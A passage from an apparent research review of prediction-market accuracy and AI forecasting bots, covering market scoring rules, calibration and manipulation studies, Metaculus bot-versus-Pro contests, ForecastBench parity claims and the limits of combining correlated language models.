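| 100 | 62.0 | 73.1% | 38.0 |
| 300 | 235.5 | 95.3% | 64.5 |

The operator can lose at most b times the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes, or 69.3 in this example, however many shares traders buy. This loss is a subsidy the operator pays for information. A higher b makes the price steadier but raises the maximum loss.

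A trader's profit or loss is the change they make in the price's logarithmic score, multiplied by b. If Yes wins, the trader who moved the price from 50% to 62.2% gains 100 × ln(0.622/0.5) = 21.9. Because the score is strictly proper, someone who trades once does best on average by moving the price to their own probability. Each trader earns only the improvement on the previous price, so a group costs the operator no more than one person would. Hanson (2007) emphasises this property in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. The same rule can handle conditional markets, which take bets on one event given another.

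### Markets against polls

The Good Judgment Project ran prediction markets alongside its polls. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compares the two, with more than 2,400 participants randomly assigned to one or the other and 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to members with good records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions, when traders may have had little reason to commit their funds.

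The comparison covered only ordinary volunteers, since it excluded superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. Operators can also combine the two methods. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that market prices combined with people's directly stated probabilities were significantly more accurate than prices alone, because the prices did not reflect everything participants knew.

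### Accuracy on today's markets

Through the autumn of 2024, US election markets put Donald Trump's chance of winning 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leading poll-based models did. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) reports daily Brier scores for the national race, where lower is better. Four markets without tight betting limits, including Kalshi, scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219.

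These scores all come from one event. Trump won the race, so a constant forecast of 58% for him scores 0.176, while one of 50% scores 0.25. The markets' lead therefore equals about eight percentage points of probability. Kalshi also did better in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all of those too, so they are far from independent tests. Kalshi supplied the trading data for the study.

A different measure reverses the ranking. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports an analysis by Clinton and Huang of over 2,500 markets from the 2024 election cycle, in which PredictIt was right 93% of the time, Kalshi 78% and Polymarket 67%. This measure checks only whether the price was on the correct side of 50%, so a price of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. It also favours platforms that list easier questions. Neither study is enough to rank the platforms in general.

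*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that the same price corresponded to different probabilities for different topics. On Kalshi, political events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time, but weather events at that price happened only about 69% of the time. Prices were also more compressed towards 50% further from resolution. Correcting for this means multiplying a price's log-odds by a factor, as in extremizing, and the average factor needed rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. Readers of a market can make this correction if they know its past results on similar questions.

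Very cheap contracts are especially poor value. In Kalshi data up to April 2025, Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned small profits. This is the favourite–longshot bias, familiar from horse racing. Unlike Le, they found only weak evidence of bias in political markets. But about two-thirds of their prices were either 10 cents or less or 90 cents or more, whereas Le excluded the most extreme prices.

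Polymarket has advertised an accuracy of 90.4% one month before resolution, again counting a forecast as correct if the price was on the right side of 50%. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, point out that 74% of its yes-or-no markets resolve "no", so always answering "no" would look fairly accurate. They examined 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen. One day before the first report, the price was above 50% for only 56% of them, compared with all 51 central-bank decisions in the same study. Low prices before surprises are not necessarily miscalibrated, but they give little warning. A week before the US strike on Iran on February 28, 2026, the contract for a strike by that date was priced at 20 cents and the one for a strike by December 31 at 75 cents, so traders thought a strike was likely but did not know when it would come.

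Research cited in *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that Manifold, a play-money prediction platform, is well calibrated overall and about as accurate as traditional prediction markets. The paper itself finds that Manifold's markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. A market corrects a shared bias only if enough informed people trade against it, and few traders know much about a stranger's personal goals, such as running a marathon.

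### What breaks a market

Thin trading is the most common problem. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House of Representatives races six days before the 2024 election, and together they attracted less than $250,000. Their prices were less accurate than a poll-based model, with a Brier score of 0.241 against the model's 0.192, and Crane and Strumpf calculate that a trader who followed the model would have made money. Higher volume only partly helps. When Bürgi and colleagues divided contracts into fifths by volume, the favourite–longshot bias was strongest in the lowest fifth, but it did not weaken steadily as volume rose across the other four.

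Wash traders can also inflate volume by buying and selling without changing their overall position. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for groups of Polymarket accounts that traded almost entirely with each other. They estimated that such trading peaked at nearly 60% of volume in December 2024, subsided after April 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October (see also Fortune, 2025). A narrower test in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026), which counts only accounts trading directly with themselves or immediately reversing a trade, found a median of 0.97% across 600 markets. That is a lower bound, so the two results are compatible. Anyone who uses volume as a sign of reliability should allow for the larger figure.

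Insider trading presents a harder choice because it can make prices more accurate. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) relates the Wall Street Journal's account of a February 2026 Kalshi market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's plans at a university fraternity event, and fraternity members bought No. The price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30. Bezos did not attend, so the trades had made the price more accurate, but at the expense of whoever took the other side.

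Makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in markets about a single person or company, compared with 0.82 cents in markets on broad economic and financial figures, even though losses to insiders should drive them away from the first group. Bartlett and O'Hara attribute this to takers who overpay for Yes in markets that mostly resolve No. These overpayments cover the makers' losses to insiders.

Manipulators trade to move the price, perhaps to make a candidate look stronger. Others can profit by trading against a false price, and research cited in *Crowds Believe in You* suggests that would-be manipulators can even improve accuracy by attracting informed traders. This protection only works if someone has the knowledge and money to respond. Manipulation is also easier to suspect than to prove. In 2024, the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that manipulation probably explained Polymarket's high prices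 for Trump, but he withdrew the suggestion two weeks later when the large trader's identity and motive became known. Other people try to change the information used to settle a market. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions traders who threatened journalists to suppress facts that would have made them lose, though it considers such cases rare.

Ambiguous questions, which Metaculus can simply annul, also cause more trouble when money is at stake. On Polymarket, someone reports the outcome to a blockchain system called UMA, and anyone can dispute the report during a set period. Holders of UMA's tokens then vote on disputes. A token holder who also owns the contract has a financial reason to vote for their own side, whatever the facts. Fan and colleagues could reproduce 98% of Polymarket's resolutions for their dated events from the first news report. That is reassuring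 about clear cases, but they had selected events that a single report could settle. Some traders look for loosely worded contracts whose literal terms differ from what most readers assume.

### AI traders

Companies now use language models to find and trade contracts they consider mispriced. Preseen, a forecasting start-up, says its co-founder Theo Summer used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. The Hindustan Times describes this as the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch, a competitor, reports that its $100,000 Kalshi portfolio gained 6% between June and September 2026. These are company claims about selected accounts, and both companies sell forecasts.

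Even if the claims are accurate, profit is weak evidence of general forecasting ability. Traders can ignore every market where they have no advantage, while a forecasting tournament also rewards accuracy on those questions. Preseen's bot finished outside the top five in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. An AI system can also check hundreds of markets a week and find errors that a person could have spotted but had no time to look for. Summer's winnings came partly from such errors. When Astral Codex Ten asked whether he could multiply his money by the same amount again, he said there was only so much easy money on Kalshi and his system had already taken it.

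Traders can sometimes profit without knowing anything about the events. In Bürgi and colleagues' data, makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, so a program could have made money just by offering to back favourites.

Luck is also hard to rule out when outsiders hear mainly about the winners. Turning $35 into $1.9 million takes about sixteen doublings. A gambler who staked everything on each fair, even-money bet would win sixteen in a row about once in 65,000 attempts, and these markets have millions of users. Hundreds of separate winning trades would be much better evidence of skill than the final balance. To show accuracy, a company would need to publish its probabilities for every question it considered, including those it did not bet on.

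Opinions differ on how automated traders will affect prices. According to Astral Codex Ten, markets should remain useful because AI labour is cheap. Hundreds of systems could trade on questions too obscure to interest a skilled person, and the price would combine forecasts from competing models. Crane and Strumpf's findings on Kalshi give this some support. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of election volume in 2024, and the direction of their trades was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. Casual traders were more partisan and had little influence on the price. Replacing casual traders with competent programs might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly.

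The opposing worry is that people will stop trading once they expect to lose. Preseen's other co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems will soon dominate Kalshi and Polymarket, leaving ordinary investors little chance of a profit. If over-optimistic takers leave, makers lose the income that covers their losses to insiders and may offer worse prices or quit. The remaining bots may also share sources and errors, and a bot that starts from the market price adds little information to it.

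Bots are most likely to displace traders whose advantage comes from reading public news carefully, because software can do this faster. Someone who knows an unpublished fact, such as a celebrity's travel plans, can still beat the bots, and can earn more when the bots are willing to accept larger bets. Markets might then keep some of people's private information but lose much of their independent judgement about public evidence.

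## AI forecasters compared with skilled humans

Metaculus has run tournaments for forecasting bots since 2024, and it gives some of the same questions to a team of Pro forecasters. The Pros scored higher in the first four contests, usually by a wide margin. In the two 2026 contests, the teams' scores were too close to show which was better. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, shows a similar trend, although critics dispute how much of the AI systems' accuracy comes from market prices.

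### Inside a forecasting bot

The simplest competitive bots are the ones Metaculus itself runs to compare language models. Each searches for recent news about the question, usually through AskNews, and pastes the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, which Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reproduces. Following the prompt, the model writes how much time is left, what the answer would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could be "no" and one way it could be "yes". It gives extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly, and ends with a probability. The bot repeats this five times and submits a combination of the answers.

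GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, runs several kinds of search in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, according to its maker. Nostreambot, the best open-source entry, takes the median of forecasts from several companies' models. Its maker included xAI's Grok because Grok's errors correlate only weakly with those of the other models.

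Many bots then adjust the number that the models produce. One method is Platt scaling, which uses resolved questions to find the values of a and b that would have made past forecasts most accurate:

log-odds of the new forecast = a + b × log-odds of the old forecast

Extremizing is the special case in which a is 0 and b is above 1. For an overconfident bot whose probabilities also tend to be too high, the best values might be a = −0.2 and b = 0.8. A 90% forecast would then become 83%, and a 10% forecast would become 12%.

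Another adjustment is to keep forecasts within a range, such as 3% to 97%. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, so a bot that raises its forecast from 97% to 99.9% gains about 3 points if the event happens and loses 340 if it doesn't. The higher forecast improves the bot's expected score only if the bot is wrong in fewer than about 1 in 116 such cases. Bots can misread a question or rely on an out-of-date article, and few makers have enough resolved questions to show that their bot's error rate is that low.

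### What each part is worth

The choice of language model made the most difference in the first four tournaments. Simple bots with the newest models placed in the top five, and Metaculus estimates that such models have been improving by about 0.9 peer-score points per question each month. More computation also helps. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 11.3 at the higher setting and 4.6 at the standard one. The eight comparisons are not fully independent because they used the same questions.

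AI forecasters need search to answer questions about current events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that uses what it has found to decide what to search for next. According to Metaculus's review, removing search in a live test made the system's Brier score 3.6 times as high. Some of the benefit of search may come from finding market prices. The choice of search service seems to matter little. Metaculus tried eleven search set-ups with one model in spring 2026, and the best two averaged 3.5 and 3.2 points, a difference well within the noise.

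The program around the model has become more valuable over time. Metaculus's best simple bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. In autumn 2025, the top five specialised bots beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question, which Metaculus equates to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. This gap probably overstates the specialised bots' advantage, because bots that finish in the top five tend to have been lucky as well as skilled.

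Metaculus also surveys bot makers about their methods and compares the answers with their bots' scores. The table compares the autumn 2025 results with the spring 2026 results from Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*. Numbers with a plus or minus sign are correlations with a bot's score.

| Part of the bot | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
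| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 among prize winners | +0.02 |
| Combining several forecasts | 86% of prize winners did so | −0.19 |
| Capping extreme forecasts | +0.48 among prize winners | −0.03 |
| Extremizing | – | −0.30 |
| Model calls per question | about 28 for winners, 7 for others | +0.20 |
| Cost per question | about $1.40 for the top 15, $0.50 for the bottom half | +0.17 |

The strong autumn results for base rates and caps disappeared in spring. None of the spring correlations is statistically significant once Metaculus corrects for testing 33 features on about 42 bots. Before this correction, four features passed the usual 5% threshold, though one or two would be expected to pass by chance. The strongest correlation was +0.42, for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast. Only prize winners had to complete the survey, so the sample overrepresents successful bots. A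 method that nearly everyone uses, such as combining several forecasts, can also be valuable without showing much correlation.

Recalibration has better support because Metaculus could compare the same forecasts with and without it. Platt scaling, a recalibration method, improved the Brier score of bots in early 2025 by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, slightly more than the improvement Dillon associated with doubling the number of human forecasters. Extremizing may have done badly because it can only push forecasts away from 50%, while Platt scaling can move them in either direction.

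Ordinary programming errors can outweigh these refinements. Nostreambot lost 80 points on one question because of an error in units, and about 150 by missing ten questions. In *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers*, participants warn that extra components and "clever" structures often hurt performance. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026.

Even the expensive bots cost much less than human forecasters. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. A client might therefore choose a bot even if it is slightly less accurate, particularly for questions that don't justify hiring a team.

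### Bots against Pro forecasters

For the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus gave ten Pros a random sample of questions from its bot tournament, and 99 of the sampled questions counted towards the result. The Pros had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period without seeing the Pros' answers. Metaculus chose the bot team by taking the ten bots with the highest totals on the tournament's other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the questions it shared with the Pros. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

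The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

If the bots forecast a 63% chance of an event, the Pros forecast 70%, and the event happens, the bots score −10.5. An average score of −20 is equivalent to the bots forecasting 57% every time the Pros forecast 70% and the event happened. An average of −1.25 is equivalent to the bots forecasting 69% in those cases.

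| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is an approximation based on the p-value of 0.935 given there. The intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 do not overlap, so the bots' improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Metaculus ran no Pro contest between those two periods, so it is impossible to say when most of the improvement happened.

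The 2026 results do not prove that the teams are equally good. The spring interval extends to a Pro lead of nearly 5 points, equivalent to the bots forecasting 67% when the Pros correctly forecast 70%. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots made up most of the difference with larger wins on the rest. The bot team was ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though there were few questions of each type.

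In Metaculus's individual rankings for spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. These rankings used total scores, however, which put bots that missed questions at a disadvantage. The bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points on the 71 questions it answered, more than six of the Pros did, but its total placed it below all ten. In summer, only four of the ten Pros beat every bot, according to Wilson.

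The gap between teams can be smaller than the gap between individuals, as it was in the Good Judgment Project. Combining forecasts may also help bots more than Pros, since the Pros had seen one another's forecasts before submitting their own. The benefit depends on choosing good bots, and the summer team would have done much worse if it had included every entrant.

The contests compare bots with human forecasters, but Metaculus notes that Pros, like other human forecasters, now use language models, so the human benchmark may also be rising. The questions all resolve within a few months and have answers that Metaculus can look up, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

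### The Metaculus Cup

In summer 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament in which people and bots compete directly, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

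The Cup result is weaker evidence than the Pro contests, although it attracted more attention. Anyone can enter the Cup, and the human participants are not necessarily among the world's best. It has only about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten, so the order of the top few places depends partly on luck. Results can also change between seasons. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third.

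Metaculus's scoring also favours bots, which can easily answer every question early and keep their forecasts up to date, while many people answer a few questions and leave. Metaculus reports that one of its simple bots ranked 33rd in a field of 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But among the 54 people who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot also ranked 33rd, below the middle.

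de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, considers Cup results more like exhibition matches than strict tests. He nevertheless changed his mind about AI forecasting. In 2025, he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the answer, but his view agrees with the results of the Pro contests.

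### ForecastBench and the parity claim

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has more questions than the Metaculus contests and uses superforecasters as its human benchmark. Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. A typical one is whether a share price will be higher on a future date than it is now. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup.

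Doing well on dataset questions mostly requires finding the right figures and working out how often they rise or fall, which suits a computer. Market questions more often require judgement about an event with few precedents.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

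The institute tested whether each system's overall score differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI, about 0.15 for two xAI submissions and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi AI and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large in the same direction would occur about 41% of the time. They may still differ in accuracy, because a test on a small or noisy sample can miss a real difference. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

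This claim has a clear advantage over earlier ones because the institute's current leaderboard uses forecasts that the systems submitted before anyone knew the answers. *AIA Forecaster*, published in November 2025, also claimed parity, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters, but it tested its system on questions that had already resolved. In such a test, a search can turn up an article written after the event, or the model may have learned the answer in training. The paper reports such leaks in 1.65% of search results. It also tested the system on 64 live markets, too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

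### A human baseline from 2024

The superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in July 2024, when 39 of them each forecast once. The AI systems on the 2026 leaderboard answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due from the forecast's squared error. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market price. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173, and a negative score means they beat the market.

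Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this comparison sets continually improving AI systems against human forecasts that are two years old. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells superforecasters' predictions and so competes with the AI systems. The company also points out that the superforecasters in the comparison worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas its own forecasters discuss questions and revise their answers. The superforecasters' 2024 accuracy may therefore understate what a superforecasting team can do, particularly now that its members can use better AI tools.

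The age of the baseline matters less if the adjustment for difficulty works well, since people's unaided forecasting skill has probably not changed much in two years. Dominus (2026) partly tests the adjustment in *The Copier Line*. The average forecaster does better relative to the market on uncertain questions than on nearly settled ones, so a different mix of questions could bias the comparison. Correcting for the mix changed the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The small sample is a larger problem, because the 95% interval for the adjusted score runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. The superforecasters' true lead over the market could therefore be very small or twice the estimate.

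A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* noted that a single model has to match the superforecasters' median, which is harder than matching one superforecaster. This matters less for Cassi AI's system, which combines several models.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a different concern that some superforecasters have raised. Developers can enter many systems in round after round, so one may eventually beat the human score by luck. Results from a system chosen in advance are therefore more convincing than those from whichever system is currently first.

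### How much comes from the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives participants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. A system can therefore do fairly well by repeating the price. Good Judgment cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute finding of a 0.994 correlation between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it saw. The superforecasters saw prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

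Dominus, a pseudonymous author, calculated what a forecaster would score by copying the price. ForecastBench reports scores on a scale it calls the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(C + d))

Here d is the forecaster's adjusted score and C is the market's average squared error, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. A higher index is better, and always answering 50% scores 50. The right-hand column below gives the equivalent Brier score for each index.

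| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Anyone copying the price shown | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

ForecastBench's own models did little better than answering 50% every time when they weren't shown the market price. Seeing the price improved their forecasts greatly, but they would have done better still by copying it exactly. These models could not search for news, so 51.5 is too low an estimate of how a well-equipped bot would score on a question without a market. The superforecasters and Cassi AI's system scored well above what copying the market price would achieve, so copying alone can't explain their results.

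Dominus also tested 527 entries separately. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. Without the correction, Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market. Dominus argues that these two deserve the more lenient test because the Forecasting Research Institute and Good Judgment had singled them out before the analysis.

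The test used the price on the day forecasts were due, although the essay describes it as a comparison with the price participants were shown. The later price was ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. This made the test harder than the essay suggests, at least for entrants who did not look up the latest price. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored better than they would have by copying the older price, but Dominus did not test how many of those leads could be due to chance.

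Readers can check much of the rest. The formula converts the superforecasters' adjusted score to 75.6, which matches their published index, and the p-values that Dominus quotes for the parity claim match the institute's. Dominus also acknowledges that the institute had already reported that the best models on market questions all had access to the crowd's forecast. The count of 442 depends on the author's own code, which is public.

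Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on the leaderboard fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The index fell because newer questions had been harder for the market, which raised C in the formula. An AI system's index from one month is therefore not comparable with a human index from another.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published preprint from the forecasting company Vaticinus, reaches a similar conclusion about leading models over 25 rounds. It finds that superforecasters added far more information in the one round that included them. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and its result about models in general does not rule out that a particular system, such as Cassi AI's, is an exception.

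The Financial Times tested the same issue on US interest-rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with its own superforecasters, who were 100% sure of a cut in September 2025 when the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. They were right, but raising a forecast from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 when the event happens. One correct forecast is also little evidence that such certainty is justified.

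A bot's use of market prices may not matter to someone who needs a good probability for a question with an active market. But an organisation asking about its own projects has no market price to give the bot, so accuracy on market questions may not carry over. The Metaculus contests are only partial evidence that it would. The bots could not see the Pros' answers, but they could look for related markets, and those that checked similar questions or markets tended to score higher in the spring survey.

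The contests also provide a rough check on ForecastBench's best system, which ranked above the superforecasters. A bot called cassi, apparently from the same company, finished behind all ten Pros on the questions they shared in spring 2026. The company submitted its ForecastBench system in May, after that tournament had ended, so the system may have improved in between. The Pros are also a stronger human benchmark than the 2024 superforecasters because they could discuss their forecasts, while the superforecasters mostly could not.

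By November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* described AI forecasters as equal to or better than the best people on traditional forecasting questions, though still weaker on conditional ones. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced a new round with superforecasters for that autumn, along with questions that require a range of values instead of a single probability. It does not appear to have released any results as of early December. A new round would remove the two-year gap, but it will answer Good Judgment's other main objection only if the superforecasters can work in teams and revise their forecasts.

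## Groups made up only of AI forecasters

An organisation could afford to run a hundred bots on every question. The evidence so far suggests that most of the benefit of combining their forecasts comes from the first few bots, and that even this benefit is small when the bots make the same mistakes.

### The twelve-model crowd

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of an AI crowd in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*. They put 31 yes-or-no questions to twelve language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The questions came from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, so nobody knew the answers when the models made their forecasts. Each model answered each question three times, and the researchers took the median of all the answers to a question as the AI crowd's forecast. They compared it with the median human forecast on Metaculus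 at about the same time. Across the tournament, 925 people forecast at least one question, so the human crowd on any single question was probably smaller.

The AI crowd had an average Brier score of 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.85). Aitchison and colleagues cite this result as a case of models matching human forecasters, but 31 questions are too few to establish that. Based on the standard deviations Schoenegger and colleagues report, the 95% interval for the difference runs from the AI crowd scoring about 0.07 better to about 0.09 worse. Narrowing that interval to ±0.02 would take nearly 500 questions, or probably fewer if the analysis compared the crowds question by question.

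The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen margin. The two crowds counted as equivalent, but only within a margin of 0.081, which the researchers themselves call wide. That margin is larger than the gap between the human crowd's score and 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

The AI crowd scored significantly better than 0.25, so it had some skill. It also beat its members' average score of 0.23. GPT-4 alone did better than the crowd, scoring 0.15. That lead was not significant, but the weaker models may have done more harm than good. The models also tended to forecast too high, giving an average forecast of 57% when only 45% of the events happened. Taking the median could not remove this bias because the models shared it.

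### Adding more bots

Metaculus tested larger teams on the 99 questions that bots and Pros shared in spring 2026. It ranked the bots by their scores on the tournament's other questions and formed teams from the top two, the top three and so on, up to all 173. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten scored about −2. A score of −2 is equivalent to forecasting just under 69% when the Pros correctly forecast 70%. Scores worsened as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at around 50 bots. The team of four scored best, but the results for small teams are too noisy to show which size is best.

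Shared errors can explain why the gains ran out so early. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, without letting them search for news. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the other two pairs were at about 0.75. The mean was 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably learned in training. Putting 0.77 into the formula for the effective number of judges gives

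3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18

The three models together are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1.3.

This calculation makes the models look more alike than they are. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and part of that error comes from the event being unpredictable. If two forecasters rightly give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, both are off by 0.7, although neither made a mistake. The human crowd's Brier score on the same questions was 0.084. Suppose unpredictability accounts for that much of each model's score, which averaged about 0.175. The models' errors would then have a correlation of about 0.48 (0.084 ÷ 0.175) even if their own mistakes were unrelated. A measured correlation of 0.77 would then imply that the mistakes themselves correlate at about 0.56, and the three models would still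 be worth only about 1.4 independent ones. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those figures come from other research and may not be comparable.

Shared mistakes are easier to see in multiple-choice tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote could not identify which one.

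Shared errors only make the gains level off, because adding equally good bots does not make an average worse in expectation. The decline beyond ten bots needs another explanation, and the likely one is falling skill. Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so each newcomer was probably weaker than those already in the team. How weak a newcomer can be without doing harm depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose that ten equally good bots each have an error variance of 1, and that V is the variance of their average. An eleventh bot has error variance v, and its errors have covariance c with that average. The variance of the new average is

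(100V + 20c + v) / 121

If all the errors are independent, V is 0.1 and c is 0, so the eleventh bot helps as long as v is below 2.1. Even a bot with twice the others' error variance would improve the forecast. If every pair of bots has an error correlation of 0.77, V is 0.793 and the eleventh bot helps only if v is below about 1.03, so a bot with 5% more error variance than the others would make the forecast worse.

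Metaculus used the median forecast for yes-or-no questions, which a few bad forecasts hardly affect. But as weaker bots become the majority, the median moves towards their answers. Adding more bots like them then changes it little, which may be why the decline levelled off. Metaculus's own bots made up 62 of the 173 bots and all used the same prompt, so many of the later additions probably resembled bots already in the team.

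### Choosing which models to combine

Metaculus suggests choosing bots that complement each other instead of going by rank, since a bot that is excellent on one topic may rank poorly overall. The identity for squared error shows how much accuracy is worth giving up for disagreement. Averaging a strong model with a weaker one beats the strong model alone if

weaker model's Brier score − stronger model's Brier score < ½ × mean squared difference between their forecasts

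If the two models' forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the mean squared difference is 0.04, and the weaker model's Brier score can be up to 0.02 worse. With a typical difference of 10 points, that limit falls to 0.005.

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic studied this trade-off on 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions. They scored the average forecast of each of the 101 possible teams of five forecasts with no more than three from any one model. The best team had two forecasts from the trained gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

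Grok was the third most accurate model by itself, but the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

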